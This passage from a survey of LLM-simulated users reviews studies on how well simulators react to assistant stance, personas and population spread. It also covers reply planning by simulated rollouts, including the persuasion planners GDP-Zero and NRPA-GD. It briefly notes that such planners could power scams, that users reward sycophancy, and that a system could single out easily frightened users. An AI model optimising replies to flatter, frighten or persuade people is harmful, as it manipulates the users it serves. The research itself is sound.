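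D = [P_sim(pushback | challenge) − P_sim(pushback | endorsement)] − [P_real(pushback | challenge) − P_real(pushback | endorsement)]

A negative D means the simulator reacts less to the assistant's stance than real users do. Any constant bias cancels out. The table shows how often each kind of user pushed back, among those who replied.

| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference | D (points) |
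|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 | +8 |

Each D compares a simulator with the real users in the same conversations, and the set of users varies slightly from row to row. The figures for the Claude models are rough because they come from only 200 conversations.

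GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched real users' overall rate of pushback much less closely than Luna did, but it better matched how much the assistant's stance affected that rate. A developer who chose between them by how well they matched the overall rate would pick Luna, which is the worse choice for comparing replies.

Luna's result depends partly on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages said that the assistant had misunderstood the request, often beginning with a phrase like "I meant". The main analysis did not count these messages as pushback. In a sample of 40 of them, about half had the user insisting on the same thing in other words. Counting that share as pushback would bring D to between −8 and −5 points, and counting all of them would bring it to +3, which is indistinguishable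 from zero.

### Simulated users who know too much

Luna is the GPT model from the previous section that mainly disputed claims it judged to be wrong. To measure this, Huang had a language model judge whether the assistant's position was correct and split the conversations by that judgment.

| Assistant's reply | Real users push back | GPT-6 Luna pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
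| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mostly reacted to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna's replies depended mostly on whether the assistant was right, even when that meant arguing against the user it was simulating. In one conversation, the user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because to an outside observer the fall takes forever and the black hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees anything fall in. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, writing as that user, explained why it fails. Similarly, people who know something find it hard to predict the behaviour of people who don't, which economists call the curse of knowledge.

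This matters for the meal-kit founder, whose two-year figure is weak. An assistant that criticizes the figure is right to challenge the founder, while one that praises the plan is wrong to endorse it. In Huang's data, real users pushed back on 19.3% of correct challenges and 12.2% of wrong endorsements, so criticism drew 7 points more pushback. For Luna the rates were 21.1% and 58.1%, so criticism drew 37 points less. An assistant relying on Luna would predict that the founder would push back on false praise, when most real founders would probably accept it. The rates come from different conversations, so they are only a rough guide to what one founder would do, but Luna gets even the direction of the difference wrong.

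Huang tried two remedies. The first was to show Luna how real users had responded in similar situations. This brought the overall amount of pushback closer to the real level, but Luna still pushed back about equally after challenges and endorsements. The second was to instruct Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This raised D by 11 points, which brought the effect of stance close to the real one in that sample. Luna corrected its own side less often, but it disputed incorrect challenges almost as often as before (52.0% of the time, down from 53.7%). Because the instruction mentioned the assistant's agreement directly, Luna may have followed it without becoming any more like a user with limited knowledge.

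The study did not assign challenges at random, and people whom an assistant challenges may hold stranger views or defend them more stubbornly than people it agrees with. The 12-point difference among real users therefore does not isolate the effect of a challenge. Language models also produced all the labels. The main judge came from the same family as Luna, and on a public dataset it found only about 45% of the disagreements that people had marked. Another judge's labels gave Luna a D near zero on a sample of 100 conversations. The split by correctness shows a striking pattern, but it was not part of the original plan and needs a randomized test.

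### Reactions to a worse assistant

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, from an experiment that did assign assistants at random. In 4,146 conversations, 897 paid participants looked for clothes and shoes with an assistant's help. In about a fifth of the tasks, they got a deliberately bad assistant that subtly misread requests, repeated questions they had already answered, offered irrelevant facts, and returned worse search results. Participants did not know that there were two versions.

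After each conversation, participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at each turn. The rate of frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and the rate of satisfaction was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one. Because the assistants were assigned at random, these differences are effects of the assistant.

The researchers used the two assistants for what they call counterfactual validation. They built simulators using only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. One simulator was a fine-tuned Gemini model. Another received three similar real conversations as examples before writing each message. For comparison, a third had only a prompt, which told it among other things that it could leave if it became too annoyed. In a shorter account of the work, also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026)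 report that the prompted simulator remained unnaturally polite and patient. The other two became more frustrated with the bad assistant and accepted fewer of its recommendations, as people had.

The table shows how much each simulator's behaviour with the bad assistant differed from people's. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

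| Behaviour | Prompt only | Examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Number of words | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The simulator with examples was closer to people than the prompted one on 10 of 11 measures, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer than the prompted one on 9. Both were still easy to detect, as a trained classifier gave simulated conversations an average 0.4% chance of being human. A simulator can evidently be easy to detect and still react in the right direction when the assistant changes.

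These statistics measure how closely simulated levels match real ones with an unfamiliar assistant, not how well the simulator predicts the size of the change between assistants. The simulated frustration is also uncertain, because a language-model judge inferred it from the text. When Meshi and colleagues tested this judge on real conversations, it exaggerated the difference between the good and bad assistants, and its ratings correlated only weakly with what participants said they had felt (0.17 for frustration). Human observers did no better, at 0.12. The bad assistant was also very bad, whereas a planner may have to choose between replies that are all reasonable.

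Tennenholtz and colleagues then collected conversations with assistants in a wider range of styles. They trained simulators on nine of these assistants and tested them on four others. A fine-tuned model imitated each assistant. One of the new assistants was extremely terse, and another was academic and wordy. The table shows how often users expressed negative sentiment.

| User | Terse assistant | Academic assistant | Difference |
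|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 11.9% | 13.4% | −1.5 points |
| Standard simulator | 26.8% | 18.0% | +8.8 points |
| With a description of the assistant | 16.4% | 15.1% | +1.3 points |
| With a state updated every turn | 18.2% | 14.5% | +3.7 points |
| With both | 12.2% | 13.6% | −1.4 points |

The standard simulator received a label based on the whole of a recorded conversation. The same practice kept the simulated shoppers in the first section from reacting differently to a better assistant. The standard simulator predicted that the terse assistant would annoy users much more than the academic one, but real users were slightly less negative about the terse one. The improved simulator writes down the user's mood, mental effort and current aim before each message, using only the conversation so far, and it also receives the assistant's instructions. With both changes, the predicted difference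 was almost exactly right.

A persona can introduce the same fault as a label if its writer has already read how the conversation ended. "Has six months of savings" describes the founder before the assistant replies. "Becomes discouraged easily" may only describe how she reacted to one particular reply, and a simulator given that description would show her getting discouraged by a better reply too.

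### A test with pairs of replies

Developers can check effect fidelity directly, but they need a suitable standard of success. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing experiments from a large online shop. Each was an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions, usually of an advertising banner. In each simulation, a language model played 1,000 customers who each saw both versions, and it predicted whether each customer would click.

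The predicted effects were much too large, but they had the right direction 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting that the new version would win. Because the real effects were small and the measurements noisy, rerunning an experiment with real customers would have agreed with the first result only 69% of the time. The simulator also tended to favour new versions, which raised its score without showing that it could tell good ones from bad ones.

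Simulated effects can also be too small. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the human effect in a collection of experiments from the website Upworthy. Developers therefore can't correct every simulator by shrinking its predicted effects by a standard amount.

The developer of an assistant that gives feedback on business plans could start with about ten kinds of difference between replies, such as praising or questioning, blunt or gentle, and long or short. For each kind, the assistant writes both versions of its reply to every user in the test and sends one at random. The developer records what users do next, including not replying. The simulator then responds to both versions in the same conversations, several times each. Persson and colleagues recommend averaging several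 answers per user, because the randomness in a single answer can distort the estimated effect.

This produces ten real effects and ten simulated ones. With 400 users per version and an outcome that about half of them show, each real effect has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the test can't reliably measure small differences. The simulator should at least be more accurate than assuming that both versions have the same effect. If the real effects average 10 points in size and the simulated ones are off by an average of 12, the developer would do better with that assumption. Comparing the effects in one half of the real users with those in the other half shows how much accuracy anyone could expect.

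The same runs can include a control question whose answer shouldn't depend on the reply, such as whether the user has started a business before. If the simulated answers differ more between the two versions of the reply than between two batches with the same version, the simulated user is changing with the reply, and the persona needs more detail on whatever differs.

If the simulated effects are wrong in a consistent way, the developer can learn a correction from the real users. Persson and colleagues write it as:

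μ(x, y\*) = E[Y | X = x, Y\* = y\*]

μ is the average real outcome among users with known attributes x for whom the simulator predicted y\*. Replacing each simulated outcome with μ gives the right effect under two conditions. First, among users with the same attributes and the same prediction, the real outcome must not depend on which reply they received. Luna would probably fail this condition, since it makes similar predictions for challenges and endorsements that real users treat differently. Second, the relationship between predictions and real outcomes must stay the same when the developer applies the correction to new simulations.

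Hut and Masoero corrected the simulator using data from before the experiment, when all customers saw the same version. They had it predict how those customers behaved, then adjusted its predictions to match what the customers had actually done. In 16 experiments, this reduced the squared error of the predicted effects about 77-fold. Much of the gain may come from shrinking the predicted effects, because the real effects were close to zero.

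The developer should therefore leave out two or three of the ten kinds of difference when fitting the correction and use them only for the final test. If the correction works for blunt and gentle replies but fails on long and short ones, it does not reflect anything general about users. Even a good result applies only to replies like those in the test. If the assistant later starts telling founders about companies that failed in the same way, the developer will need to test those replies on real users.

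## Whose reaction is predicted: personas and the variety of real users

A randomized test shows how changing a reply affects users on average, but not whether some users react very differently or whether the founder now typing is one of them. A simulator can be built to predict the average user's reaction, the spread of reactions across users, or one particular person's reaction, and it can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

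Suppose that 10% of the people who paste in a business plan have already quit their jobs. If the assistant asks a gentle question about the two-year figure, everyone rates the reply 6 out of 10. If it criticizes the plan bluntly, the other 90% find that more useful and give it a 7, but those who have quit panic and give it a 2. The blunt reply averages 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5. The table compares these people with two imaginary simulators.

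| Ratings of the blunt reply | Average | Share giving a 2 | Who gives a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real founders | 6.5 | 10% | Those who have already resigned |
| Uniform simulator | 6.5 | 0% | Nobody |
| Shuffled simulator | 6.5 | 10% | Anyone, at random |

The uniform simulator rates the blunt reply 6 in half its runs and 7 in the other half. If both simulators also rate the gentle reply 6, they get the average effect of bluntness exactly right, at +0.5. Only the shuffled simulator shows the developer that one founder in ten reacts badly, and neither identifies which founders the assistant should be gentle with.

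### What a persona prompt changes

The persona in a prompt may list demographics, tell an invented life story, reproduce someone's survey answers or describe how she writes, and the model then writes what such a person would plausibly say. To simulate a population, a developer draws many personas and combines the results:

U(u′ | h, a) = Σ_c P(c) · U(u′ | h, a, c)

P(c) is the share of users who fit persona c. Even with the right shares, the spread of reactions can be wrong. For a numerical reaction Y, such as a rating, the spread has two parts:

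Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | c]) + E[Var(Y | c)]

Variation in users' reactions has two parts. The first is how much the average reaction differs between personas, and the second is how much people who share a persona differ from each other.

In real people, the second part is usually much larger. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one European Social Survey participant, and had two models answer 15 attitude questions that the participants had also answered. The table breaks down the variance of the answers, with the total for people set to 1.

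| Respondents | Explained by persona | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini's responses vary about as much overall as people's do, but they differ too much between personas and too little within them. A developer who checked only the overall spread might miss this. Running the same persona again did not fix the problem, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the persona doesn't explain. So fifty runs of one simulated founder are likely to be much more alike than fifty real founders who fit her description.

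The models also relied heavily on the attributes closest in meaning to the question. If the founder's persona describes her as careful with money, nearly every simulated version of her may keep her job, although many careful people resign. The study used survey questions and two inexpensive models, so the exact figures may not carry over to chats.

### Why many personas can yield one voice

Adding personas helps only if the model gives different answers for different personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, ranging from nationality to hobbies, and had them fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona. Depending on the model, between 6% and 80% of a comparison group of 2,058 Americans had answers similar to those of at least one simulated person. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to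 1,100 hardly helped.

Following the persona more faithfully did not make the population more realistic either, because the simulated people looked diverse but were caricatures. When personas specified a high or low level of a trait such as extraversion, the models that followed these instructions best put the two groups more than six standard deviations apart. Personality researchers call a difference of two "huge". When the models introduced themselves in character, they mentioned their gender 89% of the time but their social class only 23%.

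Most of these models were fairly small, and none was a leading commercial one. The researchers also combined attributes at random, so their personas did not represent the same population as the Americans did. That may account for some of the mismatch, but not for the exaggerated traits.

*What Would GPT Click* (2026) found an extreme lack of variety when it simulated where people first click on a page. Despite their different personas, the simulated users together chose an average of only 1.16 different options per task. Simulating the whole population with a single prompt came closer to the real clicks. This method may be enough to forecast clicks, but it doesn't provide individual users for an assistant to talk to.

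### Measuring the distributional gap

In conversations there is no fixed list of answers to count, so researchers first have to decide which behaviours are alike. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did this for 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. They gave each simulator the goal of a real user and let it talk to an assistant. The comparison then had three steps:

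1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation. It covers requests, responses to the assistant, background information and style, and it labels what each message does, using two standard schemes.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together. An algorithm sorts them into 500 clusters.
3. The researchers compare the share of real conversations in each cluster, P, with the share of simulated ones, Q.

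The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ · Σ P(k) log [P(k) / M(k)] + ½ · Σ Q(k) log [Q(k) / M(k)]

The sums run over the clusters k, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it rises when the simulator fails to do things that people do or does things that they don't. To check the clusters, 15 people each looked at sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and correctly picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

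The researchers tested 24 simulators. The table shows some of the results, along with results for two mixtures in which one of two models, chosen at random, plays the user in each conversation. The first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM (opinion version) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
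| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Even the best simulators were far from the human baseline. HumanLM was among the best on coding but came last in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service comparison, so a simulator's realism depends heavily on the task. UserLM-8b's scores may be too favourable because it was trained on WildChat. Larger models were not reliably better.

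The clusters also show that, on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but rarely produced terse, businesslike users who just give orders. It also invented users who greet, thank and praise the assistant. Many of the simulators had similar habits, and 30% of pairwise comparisons between them gave a divergence below 0.10.

Mixing simulators helps when their errors differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together came closer to real users than either did alone, but on coding the divergence fell only from 0.246 to 0.226. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B, a similar but better simulator, gave worse results than using Gemma alone.

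Specifying behaviour worked much better. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had a model compare small groups of real coding conversations and list how the users differed. They merged the lists, counted how often each behaviour occurred and which ones occurred together, and gave each simulated user a combination drawn at those rates. For comparison, they used personas suited to coding from PersonaHub, a huge collection of machine-written personas. With GPT-5.5 as the simulator, the divergence was 0.517 without a persona, 0.537 with a PersonaHub persona and 0.309 with sampled behaviours. PersonaHub personas increased the divergence for four of the five models tested. Apparently, a model can infer little from a life story about whether someone writes in fragments or rejects the first answer.

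However, a sampled behaviour can have the same fault as a persona written by someone who knew how the conversation ended. A simulator told to reject the first answer may also reject a better one, so the spread of behaviour can look right even when the simulator wrongly predicts how users would react to a better reply. It is safer to sample habits that users have before the assistant replies, such as writing in lower case.

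### RealUserSim: profiles from real chats

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, also took their descriptions from behaviour, but kept each person's habits together. They used GPT-4o to write 7,275 profiles of WildChat users. Each profile contains any available demographic details and up to 15 instructions, with examples from the user's own messages to show the simulator how far to take each habit. One instruction is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and an example is "hmm i think the older people".

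The researchers simulated 600 real conversations, with and without the profiles, and had GPT-4o judge whether the simulated and original users matched.

| Aspect | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Sharing information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

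Technical knowledge matched almost every time even without a profile, which inflates both averages. On the other four aspects, the match rate rose from about 7% without a profile to 33% with one, but most simulated users still did not match.

Part of the improvement may come from information about the test conversations in the simulator's instructions. The researchers removed examples from those conversations but kept the instructions. In 150 of the 600 cases, the user had only one conversation, so the instructions came entirely from the conversation the simulator had to imitate.

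Zhu and colleagues also studied the handwritten instructions in τ-bench's customer scripts. When told that the customer was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." Across the test, such instructions raised GPT-5-mini's use of frustrated language from 2.1% to 16.7% and more than doubled the length of its messages, but hardly affected GPT-4o. The researchers call this directive amplification. It can make a test with the same script much harder with one simulator than with another.

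On the shopping tasks, the agent's average success rate across six simulators was 61.4% with the original scripts, 68.4% without the emotional directions, and 64.9% with real users' profiles in their place. In one failure, a simulated customer with a blunt, all-capitals style demanded a refund, and the agent took this as a request to cancel. Randomly assigning different profiles changed a simulator's result by an average of 5.9 points on shopping tasks and 8.0 on airline tasks, so the 3.5-point drop from adding profiles is uncertain. No people took part in this experiment, so it can't show which success rate is the most realistic.

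The profiles also represent only people who used WildChat. These users skew young and educated, and only 38 profiles belong to people identified as 55 or older. Tests that draw profiles at random would therefore rarely show how an assistant treats older users.

### PRISM-X: people and their simulated twins

The most direct comparison between individuals and their simulated versions comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original PRISM study, they invited back 530 participants from 52 countries. Each person talked to four assistants side by side without knowing which was which:

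- ordinary: Llama 3.1 8B as released
- pooled: the same model, fine-tuned on the preferences of all PRISM participants
- personal: fine-tuned in a similar way, with an added code that the model had learned for each participant
- prompted: an ordinary Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

The fine-tuning raised the probability of the kinds of answer participants had preferred. Each participant held four sets of conversations: on any subject, on something important to them, on a controversial issue, and on their emotional wellbeing. After each set, they ranked and rated the assistants. On a 100-point scale, they rated the personal model 5.8 points above the ordinary one, the pooled model 4.3 points above it, and the prompted model 3.6 points below it. Tailoring the fine-tuning to the individual therefore added only about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled preferences.

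The researchers then used GPT-4o to simulate a twin of each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and stated preferences for how an AI should behave. In one condition, the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same broad theme before ranking the assistants.

Both kinds of twin reproduced the human ranking of the four assistants well. Their estimates of the assistants' strengths correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 for twins that read and 0.98 for twins that talked, although the twins that read swapped the top two. This was not a hard test, because there were only four assistants and two of them were nearly tied.

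Individual rankings were much less accurate. The table uses Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of assistants that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the six possible pairs.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
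| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

The first row is a demanding standard because people gave the ratings just after the rankings. But the twins that talked also did poorly against a much easier standard, which is to always name the personal model without any information about the participant. Kirk and colleagues' estimates imply that people ranked that model first in about a third of cases, so this method would have identified the favourite about as often as these twins did.

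One reason is that the order in which the assistants were listed influenced the twins too much. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first assistant listed as the best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. Because the researchers randomized the order, this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, but it still distorted individual judgments.

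The twins also talked about a narrower range of subjects. They favoured general debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Messages from different twins were usually much more alike than messages from different people, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. On a 10-point scale, an automated grader gave people's messages 7.3 for naturalness and the twins' messages 2.3. The twins flattered the assistant more and often repeated their own profiles.

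These differences affected how the assistants behaved. In human conversations, flattery from either side tended to be followed by more flattery from the other. But when a twin became more flattering, the assistant became less flattering in its next message. A simulated conversation may therefore resemble a real one less and less as it continues. Newer simulators might do better, since GPT-4o is no longer a leading model and Kirk and colleagues used a simple persona prompt.

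The twins' rankings did favour sycophancy about as much as people's did. The two fine-tuned assistants scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on a 10-point sycophancy scale and 0.63 points higher on seeking a relationship with the user. Participants favoured both traits. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. All these judgments came within minutes of the conversation, so they don't show whether the flattery served people well later.

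### How much of one person can a simulator recover?

Giving the simulator much more information about a person does not solve the problem. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes digital twins built from each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the twins' answers correlated with the participants' own at only 0.20 on average, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying which individuals would depart from them.

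Some of this error is unavoidable. In the European survey, the best estimate from a participant's attributes correlated at about 0.44 with the participant's actual answers. The two models reached 0.28 and 0.26, so they missed some of the available information, but using all of it would still have left most of the variation unexplained.

A single past conversation reveals some of a person's habits, but apparently not all of them. In their later work on user descriptions, Mehri and colleagues studied 147 people with at least two recorded conversations each. They gave the simulator the task from one conversation and a description of behaviour from another. Any description of a real user's behaviour, even a stranger's, made the simulation more faithful, but a description of the same person helped a little more. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini was given one conversation and had to pick which of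 four others was by the same person. It was right 44% of the time with the full text and 51% with descriptions from the trained model, compared with 25% by chance. Such descriptions can therefore help link a person's anonymous chats, which is a privacy risk.

### When the average is enough

A developer needs only averages to predict which of two assistants users will like more overall, or how many messages a service will receive. A simulator that writes every user in the same voice is enough if it reproduces the average or, for a comparison, the difference between the two assistants' averages. Safety tests and checks on whether an assistant serves some groups worse need a simulator that reproduces rare and extreme reactions. Training does too, since an assistant trained only with typical simulated users may not learn to handle the others.

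For planning, the answer depends on the scoring rule V. If V is the user's rating, the blunt reply to the business plan is better because its average rating is 6.5 and the gentle reply's is 6. If V also deducts 10 points whenever a user gives a rating of 3 or less, the blunt reply's true value is 6.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.5, and the gentle reply is better. But the uniform simulator never produces a rating that low, so it still scores the blunt reply at 6.5, and the assistant sends it.

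Finding rare reactions also takes many runs. If a reply harms 1% of users, even a perfect simulator has a 61% chance of showing no harm in fifty runs. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. A developer who already suspects which users are at risk can simulate them separately and weight the results by their share of real users. In the example, this means writing some personas of founders who have already resigned, and checking their simulated reactions against those of real people in that position.

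An assistant talking to one founder needs to know which group she belongs to. A persona is a poor way to guess, but the assistant can ask whether she has handed in her notice. If it sends the gentle reply to founders who have and the blunt one to everyone else, the average rating rises to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.9, and nobody gives a 2. A less scrupulous system could use the same answer to identify which founders are easiest to frighten.

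## Choosing a reply by simulating the user's response

An assistant can ask the founder whether she has resigned, but many choices between replies don't depend on a single fact. For those, it can try each possible reply on a simulated founder and send the one that works best on average.

### The planning loop

The planning described in the first section looks only at the founder's next message. To look further ahead, the assistant drafts K replies and plays the conversation forward N times from each, until the simulated founder has written d messages or left. The scoring rule V then gives each finished conversation a number, and the assistant sends the draft with the highest average. That average estimates an expected value:

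value(a) = E[V(h_d) | h, a, c] ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ V(h_d,i)

Here h_d is the conversation after d more messages from the user, and h_d,i is how it went in run i.

Simulating more turns helps when the user reacts badly to a good reply at first. The founder might argue about her two-year figure, then check it two messages later. But each simulated message becomes part of the input for the next, so errors accumulate. If 10% of real founders left at every turn and only 2% of simulated ones did, 59% of the real founders would remain after five turns, compared with 90% of the simulated ones.

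The number of model calls also grows quickly. Each run takes d user messages, d − 1 further assistant messages and one scoring call, so N runs for each of K drafts take 2dKN calls. With three drafts, fifty runs per draft and three user messages per run, choosing a single reply takes 900 calls. Practical systems use fewer. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a minimal version for agents in text environments, with one call to propose K actions, one to predict the result of each, and one to pick the best. With five actions, that is still seven times as many calls as an agent that doesn't plan.

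### A choice between criticism and a question

Suppose the assistant has two drafts for the meal-kit founder. In one, it criticizes the plan bluntly, and in the other, it first asks where the two-year figure comes from. V is 1 if she revises the plan, 0.4 if she argues and 0 if she leaves. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Reply | Revises (1) | Argues (0.4) | Leaves (0) | Average score |
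|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism, simulated | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Question first, simulated | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Blunt criticism, real | 40% | 25% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Question first, real | 48% | 40% | 12% | 0.64 |

The planner sends the blunt criticism, although the question works better with real founders. The simulator is nearly right about founders who stay. After blunt criticism, 67% of the simulated founders who stay revise the plan, compared with 62% of the real ones. Its serious error is that simulated founders leave too rarely. If we correct only the leaving rates for the two replies, blunt criticism scores 0.52 and the question 0.65, so the planner chooses the question.

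If 35% of founders left after either reply, blunt criticism would still be the better choice, by 0.52 to 0.48. The simulator leads to the wrong choice because it predicts that 10% will leave after either reply, when bluntness actually drives many more people away. A developer could therefore run a randomized test to measure how often real users leave after each kind of reply, and use the simulator only to predict what the users who stay will do. In this example, blunt criticism is the better choice only if fewer than about 19% of founders leave after it.

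Running more simulations would make the planner more likely to choose the wrong reply, the blunt criticism. Individual runs vary so much that with fifty per reply, it would pick the blunt criticism about 80% of the time and the question otherwise. With 200 runs per reply, it would pick the blunt criticism about 95% of the time.

### Searching a tree of possible conversations

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) describes GDP-Zero, an early planner of this kind built with a language model. GDP-Zero tries to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. It uses different prompts to have one model, ChatGPT, suggest the next move (such as a logical appeal or a request to donate), write both the persuader's message and the user's answer, and estimate how well the conversation is going.

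GDP-Zero estimates the value of a point in the conversation by adding a line that asks whether the user would like to donate and having ChatGPT answer as the user ten times. It scores a donation as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1, then averages the scores.

Trying every sequence of moves would take too long, so GDP-Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go. The search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of:

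Q(s, a) + c · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value so far of making move a after the sequence of moves s, and N(s, a) is how often the search has tried it. The second term is large for moves the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. When the search reaches a new point, it estimates the value there and updates the averages along the path. At the end, the system picks the move it tried most often and sends the best-scoring message it already wrote for that move.

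A single odd answer from the simulated user could distort everything that follows it in the tree. GDP-Zero therefore stores sequences of moves rather than fixed wording, and generates up to three versions of the conversation for each sequence.

The researchers first had ChatGPT compare replies from GDP-Zero with replies from ChatGPT without planning, at 154 points in recorded conversations. With 10 simulations per reply, the judge preferred GDP-Zero's reply 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. With 50 simulations, it preferred GDP-Zero's reply 59% of the time, but each reply took 740 seconds.

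They then had paid participants talk to the chatbots. Forty used GDP-Zero, 35 used plain ChatGPT and 36 used an older system with strategies based on expert knowledge. GDP-Zero ran 10 simulations and took about 35 seconds to plan each reply. On a five-point scale, its users rated it 4.30 for increasing their intention to donate, compared with 3.77 for plain ChatGPT, and found it less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The average probability of donating was 0.79, compared with 0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The results are encouraging, but they come from a survey taken straight after the chat. Yu and colleagues also point out that the method would work just as well for a scam, because it can be given any goal.

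Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, replaced the tree with nested rollouts. Their planner, NRPA-GD, keeps a weight w for each type of move and plays whole conversations to the end, choosing each move with probability:

P(a) = exp(w(a)) / Σ_b exp(w(b))

A conversation that reaches its goal scores 1, minus 0.001 for every turn. After each of up to ten conversations, the planner updates its weights using the best conversation so far. For each move a in that conversation, it raises the weight w(a) by α(1 − P(a)) and lowers the weight of every other move b by αP(b), where α is the step size. This makes later conversations resemble the best one more closely. A second level repeats this process up to ten times.

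On the persuasion task, a ChatGPT judge preferred the one-level version of NRPA-GD to ChatGPT without planning 69% of the time, and the two-level version 77% of the time. Planning took 239 seconds with one level and 1,039 seconds with two. GDP-Zero scored 59% in the same comparison and took 636 seconds. In emotional support, language tutoring and bargaining, NRPA-GD succeeded with every simulated user. The simulated students needed just over one turn on average, and every simulated seller agreed to a deal. This perfect record is probably due more to how easy the simulated users were than to how well the planner would do with real ones.

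NRPA-GD also departs from the formula above by learning from the best conversation it finds rather than the average. A reply that works on only one founder in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten runs, and the planner would then learn from that lucky run. This makes the planner especially likely to choose replies that the simulator overrates.

### Planning for a particular kind of user

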